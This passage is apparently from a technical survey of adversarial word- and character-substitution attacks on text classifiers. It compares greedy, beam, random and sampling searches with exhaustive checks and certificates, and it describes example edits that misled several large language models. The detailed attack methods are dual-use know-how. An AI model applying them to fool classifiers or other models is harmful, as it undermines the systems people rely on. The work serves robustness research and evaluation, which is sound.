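| Greedy search | W² × T | 1,050 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | b × W² × T | 7,700 |
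| Genetic algorithm, 60 texts, 20 generations | g × p × T | about 6,000 |
| Particle swarm, 60 texts, 20 rounds | g × p × W × T | about 120,000 |

Real attacks usually need fewer queries, because they stop when they succeed and because many words have fewer than five permitted substitutes. Yoo and colleagues measured the average number of queries against BERT on Yelp reviews, with all searches choosing from the same allowed texts. Word importance ranking with the unknown-word token took 187 queries, greedy search 810, the genetic algorithm 5,098, beam search with a width of eight 5,546, and particle swarm optimisation 20,279.

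On shorter texts, greedy search can take fewer queries than word importance ranking. For one-sentence film reviews under the same constraints, greedy search took 35 queries and word importance ranking took 28. But on SNLI, where the model compares two short sentences, Berger and colleagues found that greedy search took 7 and word importance ranking took 26. This is because the constraints allow few substitutes. Berger and colleagues calculated that the average word in the embedding has 0.72 neighbours close enough to qualify, before any check on grammar or sentence meaning. Ranking uses a query on every word, including those that cannot change, while greedy search queries only the substitutes that exist.

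## What can be proved about greedy and random search

A search that tries only a small fraction of the allowed texts can still have high coverage if it tries the right ones. Complexity theory can show how hard it is for any method to find those texts on the hardest inputs. Greedy and random search also have guarantees under specific assumptions.

### Finding, proving and counting

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, distinguish four problems and give a complexity class for each.

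| Problem | Class |
|---|---|
| Find one adversarial example | in NP |
| Find the adversarial example with the fewest edits | NP-hard |
| Prove that there is none | in coNP |
| Count them | #P-hard |

A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. Finding an adversarial example is in NP, because one run of the model confirms a candidate. Proving that none exists is in coNP, because a single adversarial example refutes the claim, but a true claim may have no short proof. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

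*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) shows that finding the substitutions that give a wrong label the highest score is NP-hard. The proof assigns a number to each word and zero to its substitutes, and makes the score rise as the total approaches a target. An attack that always found the highest-scoring text would therefore solve subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers add up exactly to the target.

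Counting all of a network's unsafe inputs is harder than finding one. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) studies networks with numerical inputs, such as one that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Finding one unsafe input for these networks is NP-complete, and the paper proves that counting them all is #P-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a network with exactly one unsafe input per solution, so anyone who could count the unsafe inputs could count the solutions. The paper also gives an exact counting algorithm, which splits the input space until every region is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, but it is too slow even for moderately large networks.

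Full set coverage is at least as hard as counting, because a search that lists every member of A(x), and can tell that the list is complete, has also counted them. Listing the members can take far longer than counting them. If A(x) has 3.7 billion members, writing them out takes 3.7 billion steps, even if the total is already known. Measuring partial coverage also requires the size of A(x), because the exact share of adversarial examples an attack found can't be calculated without it.

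*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows that for some classes of transformer, the type of network that includes BERT, no algorithm can always decide whether there is an input, of any length, that produces a given output. Limiting the length makes the problem decidable, though still hard. Word substitution keeps the length fixed, so checking every allowed text would eventually finish.

All these results concern the worst case. No fast method works for every network unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms. But the proofs use networks designed to be difficult, and a trained sentiment classifier may be much easier to search. The results also apply to every search method, so they give no reason to prefer either greedy search or random sampling over the other.

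### Checking every text within a few edits

The problem becomes easier with a fixed limit on the number of edits. For a text of W words with T substitutes each, the number of allowed texts with at most r edits is no more than

C(W, r) × (T + 1)^r.

Yang and colleagues point out that for any fixed r, the number of texts within r edits grows no faster than the r-th power of W × (T + 1). Running the model on one text takes polynomial time, so checking them all does too. Within r edits, this check solves all four problems and gives full input coverage and full set coverage. The list of texts also serves as a proof that others can rerun, which is useful because a bug may cause an attack to report no adversarial examples.

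The check still requires a lot of computation because of the exponent. The table gives the exact number of texts for a 215-word review with five substitutes per word, and the time needed to check them at a thousand texts a second.

| Maximum edits | Texts to check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,075 | 1 second |
| 2 | 576,200 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 205 million | 2.4 days |
| 4 | 54 billion | 1.7 years |

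Yang and colleagues stopped at three edits on film reviews because four took too long. Attacks usually allow many more. A limit of one word in ten permits up to 21 edits in this review, which gives about 3 × 10⁴³ possible texts. This limit also grows with the length of the text, so r is not fixed and the polynomial bound no longer applies.

The one-edit check is the first step of full greedy search. Beyond one edit, greedy search, like beam search, gives up certainty to save queries. Yang and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their attack, which builds up texts one position at a time. Keeping every combination would guarantee finding the best adversarial example, but the number of combinations would grow exponentially. Keeping only the best K makes the attack fast but removes the guarantee.

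### When greedy search gets close to the best score

Lei and colleagues identify a condition under which greedy search has a guarantee for attacks that make more than one edit. Let f(S) be the highest score for the wrong label that an attack can reach by changing only words in the set S. Since the attack may leave any of those words unchanged, adding a word to S never lowers f. The function is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that adding a word to a set raises f by at least as much as adding the same word to any larger set that contains the first set.

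Suppose the attack may change m words, and the best choice of m words would raise the score by G. At any point, adding all of those words to the ones already chosen would close the remaining gap to G. With diminishing returns, one of them must close 1/m or more of the gap by itself, and greedy search picks a word at least as good. After m steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/m)^m × G, which is less than G/e. Greedy search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible increase.

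The guarantee applies to a search that needs more queries than the greedy attacks in the previous section. Those attacks keep each substitute they choose, but calculating f(S) requires finding the best combination of substitutes for all the words in S, which can take (T + 1)^k queries for k words. The two methods agree only if the best substitute for each word does not depend on the other words.

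Lei and colleagues argue that two simplified networks satisfy the condition. One is a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries information forward. Their proof requires that the network carry forward only a single number, have positive weights, and use an activation function that never decreases and flattens out as its input grows. ReLU, a very common activation function, does not flatten out.

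The other is a convolutional network, which applies filters to windows of consecutive words and keeps each filter's highest response. The theorem assumes that the windows do not overlap, that the output weights are not negative, that no substitute lowers any filter's response, and that the network has no dropout or softmax layer. But these assumptions are not enough when a window contains more than one word. Suppose a filter's highest response is 1.5, and two words in another window contribute nothing now but would each add 1 if replaced. Either edit alone leaves the highest response at 1.5, while both together raise it to 2. The second edit therefore adds more than the first, violating diminishing returns. The result holds if each window contains one word and each word has one substitute.

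The networks that Lei and colleagues attacked were far from these simplified cases. Their convolutional network used windows of three words, and their recurrent network had 512 hidden units.

*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tested directly for submodularity on 300 inputs, 100 from each of three datasets, and found only one with a submodular objective. In an example with BERT, a substitution raised the wrong label's probability by 2.92 millionths in the original text, but by 4.77 millionths after another word had been replaced with "cinema". Most texts therefore seem to have edits that strengthen each other, like those in the eight-text example.

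Liu and colleagues prove a different guarantee for a local search that can also undo or exchange earlier substitutions, unlike greedy search, the special case that can only add them. If the objective is submodular and at least one word has three or more substitutes, local search reaches at least half the best possible score. Otherwise, the guarantee weakens the more the objective violates diminishing returns. For one film-review sentence, they calculated a guaranteed score very close to 0.5, the point at which the model's answer changes. But they had to check every allowed text to calculate it, so they already knew the best one.

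Even where the 63% guarantee holds, it does not ensure that the label flips. Suppose the wrong label starts at a probability of 0.10 and the best allowed text raises it to 0.70. Greedy search is then guaranteed to reach only 0.10 + 0.63 × 0.60, or about 0.48, which is too low to flip the label. A flip is guaranteed only if the best text reaches about 0.73. In the eight-text example, which is not submodular, greedy search achieved 70% of the possible increase and still did not flip the label.

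The guarantee also applies only to the score of one text, not to the other adversarial examples. It is the same whether the model gets one allowed text wrong or a billion. At most, it could help with input coverage by limiting the misses to inputs on which even the best attack only narrowly fools the model.

### How many random draws are needed

Random sampling has guarantees that do not depend on how the model works. Suppose a share p of the allowed texts is adversarial, and an attack draws texts uniformly and independently. Each draw misses with probability 1 − p, so all n draws miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one adversarial example is

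1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p when p is small.

| Adversarial share of allowed texts | Draws for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

The number of allowed texts does not appear in the formula, so a long review is no harder to attack than a short sentence if the same share of its allowed texts is adversarial.

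Input coverage is the average of this probability over all breakable inputs, so it depends on how p varies between them. Suppose p is 1% for half of the inputs and 0.001% for the other half. With 1,000 draws per input, the attack breaks nearly all of the first half and about 1% of the second, so input coverage is about 50%. Putting the average p, about 0.5%, into the formula would instead give 99%.

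Set coverage does depend on the number of allowed texts, N. A single draw picks any particular text with probability 1/N, so n draws include it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^n. This holds for every adversarial example, so the expected set coverage is also

1 − (1 − 1/N)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−n/N).

If a search draws uniformly at random, with replacement, from N allowed texts, its expected coverage of the adversarial ones is about 63% after N draws, 95% after 3N and 99% after 4.6N. Without replacement, the expected coverage after n draws is exactly n/N, but full coverage still requires drawing every text unless all the adversarial ones come early, which is unlikely.

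The 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word and at most four edits has about 3.2 million allowed texts. If one in a thousand is adversarial, 2,995 random draws with replacement have a 95% chance of finding at least one, but their expected set coverage is 0.09%, or about 3 of the 3,200 adversarial texts. Finding all of them would take about 27 million draws on average, over eight times as many queries as trying each text once.

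Random draws can also estimate p without finding most of the adversarial examples. To get within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ, Yang and colleagues derive a sufficient number of draws from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error:

n > ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Counting the adversarial texts exactly is #P-hard, but about 4,800 random draws are enough to estimate their share of the allowed texts to within 2.5 percentage points with 99.5% confidence, however many texts there are. Without an edit limit, though, the sentence has 3.7 × 10¹⁵ allowed texts, and 2.5% of them is about 90 trillion, so an estimate this rough cannot distinguish a robust input from one with trillions of adversarial examples.

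Greedy and random search also support different conclusions when they fail. A failed greedy search proves that no single-word edit fools the model, but it doesn't limit how common adversarial examples with more edits could be. If none of 1,000 random draws fools the model, we can be 95% confident that less than 0.3% of the allowed texts are adversarial, but a single-word edit may still fool the model.

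### Samplers that reach everything in the limit

A Markov chain sampler, such as Metropolis-Hastings, chooses each text based only on the current one. If it can get from any allowed text to any other in some number of steps, it will eventually visit all of them with probability 1, because their number is finite. For Metropolis-Hastings, this requires proposals that connect all the allowed texts and a target π that gives each of them a positive probability. The sampler must also keep running after its first success. The attack by Zhang and colleagues stops at the first label change, and because it takes its words from a shortlist, its proposals do not in general connect all the allowed texts.

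Even a sampler that meets every condition visits at most one new text per step, so it needs at least as many steps as there are texts. In the long run, the average time between visits to a text is one divided by its probability under π. If all 3.7 × 10¹⁵ texts are equally likely, that is 3.7 × 10¹⁵ steps. Favouring adversarial texts makes it much easier to find one, but not to find them all. If 3.7 billion texts are adversarial and the sampler divides half its time equally among them, it will return to any particular one only about every 7.3 billion steps.

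The sampler can also stay in one region for a long time. If every way out passes through texts with a thousandth of the current text's score, and proposals are symmetric, the sampler accepts on average only one in a thousand proposals to move to those texts. An attack limited to 200 proposals, like that of Zhang and colleagues, will probably not leave the region.

### Finite and continuous attackability

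Paraphrases can change several words at once, and no fixed list of substitutes generates them all. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, therefore approximate the paraphrases of a text by a continuous space with q dimensions. A second language model, the proxy, measures how far each paraphrase is from the original, and the attacker must stay within a distance η. Close to the original text, the paper treats both the proxy and the attacked model as linear. An attack in this simplified space can then change the answer exactly when

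η√Σ > γ,

where γ is the distance from the original to the attacked model's decision boundary and √Σ is the greatest movement towards it per unit of proxy distance. The eigenvalue in the title is an upper limit on Σ that holds whatever the direction of the boundary.

Continuous attackability is the share of inputs that satisfy this inequality. Finite attackability is the share for which a particular search finds a real paraphrase that changes the answer. If a search fails on all of 100 independently chosen inputs, finite attackability for that search is at most 3% with 95% confidence, but a better search might still succeed on most of them.

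Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give three conditions under which a finite search can stand in for the whole continuous space:

- **Dense coverage.** Every point within distance η − δ of the original has a candidate within δ of it. The search then achieves at least (η − 2δ)√Σ of movement towards the boundary, compared with a maximum of η√Σ. If δ is a tenth of η, it achieves at least 80% of the maximum, and a failure rules out attacks within 80% of the original distance limit.
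- **Enough random candidates.** Independent draws will probably produce a dense cover if every part of the space has some minimum chance of selection. The number needed grows roughly as δ^(−q), so with 32 dimensions, halving δ takes about four billion times as many candidates.
- **Search in the most effective direction.** If the candidates lie along the direction that moves the text fastest towards the boundary, and every point on that line up to η is within δ′ of one, the search achieves at least (η − δ′)√Σ. Five evenly spaced candidates can be enough for 90% of the maximum, whatever the value of q.

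The contrast between the last two conditions helps explain why a guided search can succeed where random sampling fails. But the guided search requires the attacked model's gradients, and real paraphrases must exist in the right places. The condition on random candidates does not apply to samplers that draw from a finite set of actual texts. All three conditions concern how far a search can move a text towards the boundary, so they bear on whether it finds one adversarial example, not on how much of the full set it finds.

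Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, a classifier of sentiment in financial news, using 185 sentences with a median of 35 paraphrases each. Trying every paraphrase broke about 39% of the sentences, while continuous attackability reached 97%. Trying only four paraphrases per sentence broke 11%. Along the effective direction, the largest gap between paraphrases typically spanned 83% of the permitted distance.

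Dividing 39 by 97 does not give input coverage, because points in the continuous space need not correspond to real sentences and the linear model overestimates how easily the answer changes. In a separate test with continuous changes to the input, the linear approximation was accurate only up to a proxy distance of about 0.03, but every usable paraphrase was at least about 0.25 away. The theory was better at ranking inputs. When used to predict which sentences had a successful paraphrase within the median distance, it ranked a vulnerable sentence above a resistant one 91% of the time.

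## Experiments that check every allowed text or a random sample of them

When the rules allow few enough edited texts, a researcher can run the model on all of them and learn exactly which breakable inputs an attack missed. When there are too many to check, the researcher can still estimate the share the model gets wrong from a random sample. Researchers have done both, mostly with short texts, tight edit limits and models that are small by current standards.

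### HotFlip against a full check

*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* compares HotFlip with a check of every allowed text in nine settings. Each setting specifies which edits an attack may make and how often, such as up to two deletions of a stop word and up to two synonym replacements. At the word level, the attack may delete one of five stop words, duplicate a word, or replace a word with its closest synonym. At the character level, it may imitate typing errors by swapping two neighbouring characters, deleting one, inserting one from an adjacent key, or replacing one with a character from an adjacent key. In one film review, two synonym replacements turned "a dream cast" into "a dreaming casting" and changed the classifier's answer from positive to negative.

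For n test inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, the paper defines

exhaustive accuracy = (number of inputs for which f(z) = yᵢ for every z in S(xᵢ)) / n,

where S(x) here includes the unedited text. HotFlip accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still gets right after the attack. It can never be lower than exhaustive accuracy, because HotFlip tries only some of the allowed texts. If inputs that the model gets wrong from the start count as wrong in all three accuracies, then

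input coverage = (accuracy − HotFlip accuracy) / (accuracy − exhaustive accuracy).

The researchers trained a word-level classifier of SST-2 film reviews with their own method, which combines adversarial examples and mathematical bounds. The attack may make up to two stop-word deletions, two duplications and two synonym replacements. The classifier's accuracy is 78.8% on the original reviews, 68.1% under HotFlip and 55.1% under exhaustive search. Of every 100 reviews, 23.7 are therefore breakable and HotFlip breaks 10.7, an input coverage of about 45%. Relying on HotFlip alone would overstate the model's robust accuracy by 13 points.

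The next table shows the same calculation for models with ordinary training. Its last column gives HotFlip's coverage on models trained against HotFlip.

| Text and permitted edits | Accuracy | HotFlip accuracy | Exhaustive accuracy | Input coverage | Coverage after HotFlip training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, characters: swap, replace | 87.5% | 71.5% | 60.1% | 58% | 53% |
| News, characters: delete, replace | 87.5% | 79.0% | 62.5% | 34% | 29% |
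| News, characters: insert, replace | 87.5% | 79.1% | 59.0% | 29% | 21% |
| Reviews, words: delete, synonym | 82.4% | 68.9% | 64.4% | 75% | 51% |
| Reviews, words: duplicate, synonym | 82.4% | 55.8% | 47.9% | 77% | 49% |
| Reviews, words: delete, duplicate, synonym | 82.4% | 54.8% | 42.4% | 69% | 40% |
| Reviews, characters: swap, replace | 77.0% | 36.5% | 23.0% | 75% | 20% |
| Reviews, characters: delete, replace | 77.0% | 50.7% | 25.8% | 51% | 25% |
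| Reviews, characters: insert, replace | 77.0% | 51.0% | 24.4% | 49% | 13% |

Coverage on the ordinary models ranges from 29% to 77%, and in all nine settings it is lower on the model trained against HotFlip. The last row has the largest proportional fall in coverage. There, training cut the share of inputs that HotFlip could break from 26.0% to 5.7%, but the share that some allowed text could break fell only from 52.6% to 42.7%. Measured by HotFlip, training reduced the share of breakable inputs by more than three quarters, but the actual reduction was about a fifth. The news figures in the last column are less precise because only 1.7% to 4.2% of the news inputs remain breakable after training. Rounding alone could move the 53% figure by about six points either way.

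HotFlip combines a gradient estimate with beam search, and these results don't separate their effects. The attack may have missed an input because the gradient estimate ranked a good edit too low, or because the beam search dropped a text that would have led to an adversarial example.

The researchers kept the settings small enough to check every allowed text. A 56-word text has at most 68,002 allowed versions with four stop-word deletions and two synonym replacements. A 300-character text with four deleted characters and one replaced character has about 20 billion, so for news articles they allowed edits only in the first 30 or 35 characters. Their exhaustive accuracy is exact for those edits, but an article that passes could still fail if the attack changed a later character.

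Wider limits would also break more inputs, by an amount that depends on the type of edit. When the researchers raised the limit on duplicated words from one to four, exhaustive accuracy fell by at least 17.5 points with ordinary training and by 11.4 points for the most robust model. Raising the limit on synonyms in the same way lowered that model's exhaustive accuracy by only 1.9 points.

### Every replacement of up to four words

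Yang and colleagues exhaustively checked word substitution alone, with up to five substitutes per word. They took the substitutes from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks meanings into basic components, and used word embeddings to pick the closest ones. They drew 200 test inputs and ran the model on every text within one edit of each, then two, three and four. The table gives the share of inputs for which at least one of those texts fooled BERT. MR consists of film reviews averaging 20 words.

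| Maximum words changed | MR | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 12.7% | 71.4% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 25.9% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 56.5% | 38.5% | 92.4% |
| 4 | 67.5% | not run | 93.6% |

Full greedy search is certain to break an input only when one edit is enough. Among inputs that can be broken within four edits, 70% on MR need more than one edit, compared with 24% on SNLI, so greedy search could miss a larger share on MR.

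The IMDB column stops at three edits because the checks take so long. Proving that a review had no adversarial text within two edits took about four minutes on average, and proving it for three edits took 6,448 seconds, or nearly two hours. When a review did have an adversarial text within three edits, finding one took 8 seconds on average, because the check can stop at the first one.

In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues compared three attacks that used these substitutes and could change at most 25% of the words: TextFooler, which is greedy; SemPSO, the particle swarm attack by Zang and colleagues; and Yang and colleagues' own attack, pseudo-dynamic programming (PDP). Like beam search, PDP keeps the best K texts at each step. To choose the next word to change, it tries the substitutes for each remaining word on a few of those K texts, drawn at random with better texts more likely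 to be drawn. The table gives the success rates against BERT.

| Attack | MR | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 33.8% | 71.4% | 63.6% |
| SemPSO | 60.7% | 87.1% | 58.7% |
| PDP | 65.0% | 89.9% | 84.5% |

The stochastic search, SemPSO, does much better than the greedy one, TextFooler, on both sets of film reviews but worse on SNLI. The ranking on each dataset was the same when the attacks targeted a recurrent network instead of BERT. The edit limit may explain the reversal on SNLI. Attacks are allowed to change only the second of the two SNLI sentences, which averages eight words, so a third substitution usually makes an adversarial example invalid. Particle swarms accumulate substitutions by copying them between texts, so many of the adversarial examples SemPSO found may have exceeded the limit. SNLI also has far more inputs that a single edit can break, which favors TextFooler.

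All three attacks ran on the same inputs, so PDP's results put a ceiling on the coverage of the other two. On MR, PDP broke 621 of 956 reviews and TextFooler broke 323. At least 621 were breakable, so TextFooler's input coverage was at most 52%. The same calculation gives these ceilings:

| Attack | MR | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 52% | 79% | 75% |
| SemPSO | 93% | 97% | 69% |

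True coverage is lower if PDP also missed some breakable inputs. The comparison gave each attack the same substitutes and edit limit but did not equalise the number of queries, so part of PDP's advantage may come from trying more texts.

On MR, dividing the attacks' success rates by the full check's four-edit figure of 67.5% gives only rough estimates of coverage: about 50% for TextFooler, 90% for SemPSO and 96% for PDP. These estimates are below the ceilings, but the two experiments used different inputs, and with a sample of 200 the 67.5% is uncertain by about 6.5 points either way. The edit limits also differ. The attacks could change a quarter of the words, which is five in a 20-word review but only one in a seven-word review, while the full check allowed up to four edits in both. On IMDB, the same division gives PDP an impossible coverage of 234%, because the attacks could change about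 53 words in an average review while the full check stopped at three.

### How common adversarial texts are

Yang and colleagues also estimated the share of allowed texts that the model gets right, which they call PR:

PR = (number of texts in S(x) with f(x′) = y) / (number of texts in S(x)).

The share of adversarial texts is 1 − PR. For each of 1,000 inputs per dataset, the study drew 5,000 texts uniformly from those with at most 25% of the words changed. By the Hoeffding bound in the previous section, that is enough to estimate each input's PR to within 2.5 points with 99.5% confidence.

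For BERT on IMDB, PR was above 0.9 on 90.66% of the inputs, even though PDP found adversarial texts for 89.9% of the reviews it attacked. If both samples are representative of the same set of reviews, at least 80% of reviews have an adversarial text that PDP can find but survive more than nine in ten random edits. On MR, 90.97% of inputs had a PR above 0.9 for BERT, compared with 79.22% for the recurrent network.

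The random edits also changed far more words than the successful attacks did. If every word in a 215-word review has five substitutes, about 93% of the allowed texts change the maximum of 53 words. PDP's adversarial examples changed an average of 4.5 words. BERT's prediction for a review thus usually stays the same after dozens of random synonym replacements, but a few chosen replacements can change it.

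Yang and colleagues conclude that this explains why BERT works well on ordinary noisy text even though attacks break it easily. The conclusion holds if ordinary variation in wording resembles a random choice of synonyms. Robustness to random synonyms does not protect the model against an attacker who searches for the ones that cause errors.

A PR above 0.9 doesn't mean an input is hard for random search either. If 5% of the allowed texts are adversarial, PR is 0.95, and 59 random draws have a 95% chance of finding one. Random search fails only when adversarial texts are much rarer than the study's margin of error of 2.5 points. The share of inputs for which all 5,000 draws were harmless would be more informative, because random search with the same budget would have missed those inputs. For each such input, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.06% of the allowed texts are adversarial.

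### Estimating failures that random draws miss

Later work has tried to estimate the probability of much rarer failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up a benchmark for estimating how often small transformers predict a particular next token on random inputs. The inputs came from eight sources, such as English words or pieces of Python code. Estimating this frequency is the same problem as estimating the adversarial share of S(x) if we treat that token as the error and draw the allowed texts uniformly.

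The reference answers come from running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each source. The experiment then used tokens that the model predicts with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method a budget of about 65,000 model runs. With that budget, plain random sampling has a 48% chance of seeing the most common of these tokens at least once, and a 0.007% chance of seeing the rarest.

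Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws the texts of interest more often than they would normally occur and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the original probability of a text and q(x) the probability under the new sampling scheme, the estimate is the average of

p(x) / q(x)

over all draws, with a zero for every draw that doesn't produce the token. Suppose 10 of a million equally likely texts are adversarial, and the new scheme draws one of those 10 half the time, each with probability 1/20. Each success has a weight of (1/1,000,000) / (1/20) = 0.00002, and half the draws succeed, so the average is 0.00001, which is the right answer.

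Suppose the scheme can find only 5 of the 10, and again succeeds half the time. It finds each of the five with probability 1/10, so the weight is 0.00001 and the estimate is 0.000005, half the true value. A search with incomplete set coverage therefore underestimates the risk, and the error can't be detected from the search's results alone.

Wu and Hilton's simpler scheme chooses each token independently, favouring those that the gradient suggests will help. The other is a Metropolis-Hastings sampler that changes one random position at a time and scores the whole text, so it can favour combinations of tokens. They scored each estimate by

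p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is now the true probability and q the estimate. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. The table gives the average scores.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation from internal values | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis-Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

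The independent scheme is best on the smallest model, and the Metropolis-Hastings sampler is best on the largest. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which also make greedy search fail. None of the methods is accurate. A method would score about 1.48 if all its estimates were eleven times too high or nearly four times too low. The scores also include a correction that Wu and Hilton fitted to the known answers, which wouldn't be available in practice.

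Both importance-sampling methods must find texts that trigger the event, so they fail when the search fails. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating how often that hash occurs is easy, because the outputs behave like random numbers.

The extrapolation method is meant to exploit this difference. It records the model's internal values on about 65,000 random inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This produces 4.3 billion artificial records, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The calculation is valid only if the two parts are independent, which they are not. The method improved with far more samples but levelled off, and it still performed worse than importance sampling.

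Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examined the uncorrected estimates on the same benchmark. For the rarest tokens, both importance-sampling methods often found no triggering text and gave an estimate of exactly zero. From the search alone, a reader could not distinguish this result from that of a model that never fails. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

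Parulekar and Liu's alternative splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with a population of internal states and keeps those that come closest to producing the token. It then copies them, varies the copies at random, and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the states pass each of nine thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. This method had less overall bias than the extrapolation, though its errors varied more from token to token. When the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, the extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate.

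Working with internal states removes the need to find a text, but some of those states may not correspond to any real text, so an estimate could count failures that no attacker could cause. The reference answers are also uncertain, because an event with a probability of one in a billion should turn up only about four times in 4.3 billion draws, which gives a relative standard error of 48%.

### Attacks that need two edits at once

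In a study of programming by example, greedy search failed completely in a space of a few hundred candidates. Programming by example means inferring a program from a few pairs of inputs and outputs, as a spreadsheet does when it fills in a column from a few completed cells. Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, looked for changes to those examples that make the system infer the wrong program. This attack edits the examples the system learns from rather than a text to be classified, but in both cases the attacker searches a finite set of permitted edits for one that causes an error.

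Suppose the examples are "Ada Lovelace" with the output "Ada" and "Grace Hopper" with the output "Grace". The intended program returns the first word. If an attacker changes the output "Grace" to "Hopper", one example matches a program that returns the first word and the other matches a program that returns the second, so the system's rule for breaking ties may pick the wrong program.

Si and Zhang built tasks in which the right program and a rival disagree on one, two or three of the examples, a number they call the margin. Each edit can make one of those examples fit the rival instead of the right program. On 30 tasks at each margin, they compared a greedy search, a beam search of width 32 and a search that tried every combination of replacements from a fixed pool.

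| Margin | Edits allowed | Combinations | All combinations | Greedy search | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 153 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 21 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 210 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With two edits allowed, every task at margins 2 and 3 was breakable, but greedy search broke none, so its input coverage was zero. Any first edit leaves the right program in first place and accuracy on new inputs unchanged. Greedy search therefore scores all first edits equally and cannot identify one that would work with a second.

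Beam search got a perfect score in this experiment because it checked every allowed text. There are only 18 or 21 possible first edits, so a beam of width 32 keeps them all and then tries every pair. The score is little evidence of how well beam search would do with thousands of possible first edits.

Si and Zhang also drew replacements at random. On eight hand-built tasks where one well-chosen edit always succeeded, a single random replacement from the same pool succeeded in 11% of trials. If every task had that rate, at least one of 20 random draws would succeed about 90% of the time, so random search with a modest budget might have broken nearly all of the tasks.

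A search of all combinations covers only the replacements in its pool. Using 100 candidate replacements per example, Si and Zhang found that a single edit could break one of 79 tasks from SyGuS, a public benchmark, which they had missed with a pool of 20. The same limit applies to every full check of synonym substitutions, since an input that passes could still fail with a longer list of synonyms.

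Si and Zhang then put the examples from 20 one-edit tasks into prompts for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models answered every task correctly with the original examples and none with the altered ones. The edits therefore affect much larger models, but Si and Zhang did not search for other edits to those prompts, so they did not measure coverage for these models.

### Longer texts and larger models

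For long texts, a mathematical certificate can sometimes replace a full check. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* calculates, layer by layer, a range containing the model's internal values for every allowed text. If the correct label scores highest everywhere in the final range, no allowed text can make the model misclassify the input. True robust accuracy therefore lies between the share of inputs with a certificate and the share that survives an attack. The attack here is a genetic algorithm with a population of 60 texts, run for 40 generations. The table gives both limits for convolutional networks on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

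| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With random allowed texts added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| To make certification possible | 74.2% | 75.0% |

In the last row, the best possible search could have broken only another 0.8% of the reviews. The model gets about 81% of the reviews right before any attack, so the genetic algorithm broke about 6% of the reviews, out of at most 6.8% that could be broken. Its input coverage was therefore at least 88%. A search can have high input coverage even when it tries only a very small part of S(x).

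For the ordinary network, coverage is at least 91%, because the attack removed about 81 of the original 89 points of accuracy. The network trained on random edits (middle row) stays correct under attack on 35.2% of reviews but has a certificate for only 0.3%. Either the genetic algorithm missed many adversarial texts or the certificates are too cautious, and we can't tell which from these numbers.

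Certificates for character edits leave similar gaps. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) shows how to calculate a limit on how much inserting, deleting or replacing one character can change a convolutional classifier's output. If the correct class leads by more than this limit, no single edit can change the prediction. The method needs only one run of the model and is about 10,000 times faster than earlier ones. It certified 38.80% of news articles against one edit and 13.93% against two.

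Results from small spaces do not show whether coverage rises or falls as S(x) grows. A search tries a smaller share of a larger space, but that space may contain many more adversarial texts, and input coverage requires finding only one. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, TextFooler succeeded twice as often on long IMDB reviews as on short MR ones.

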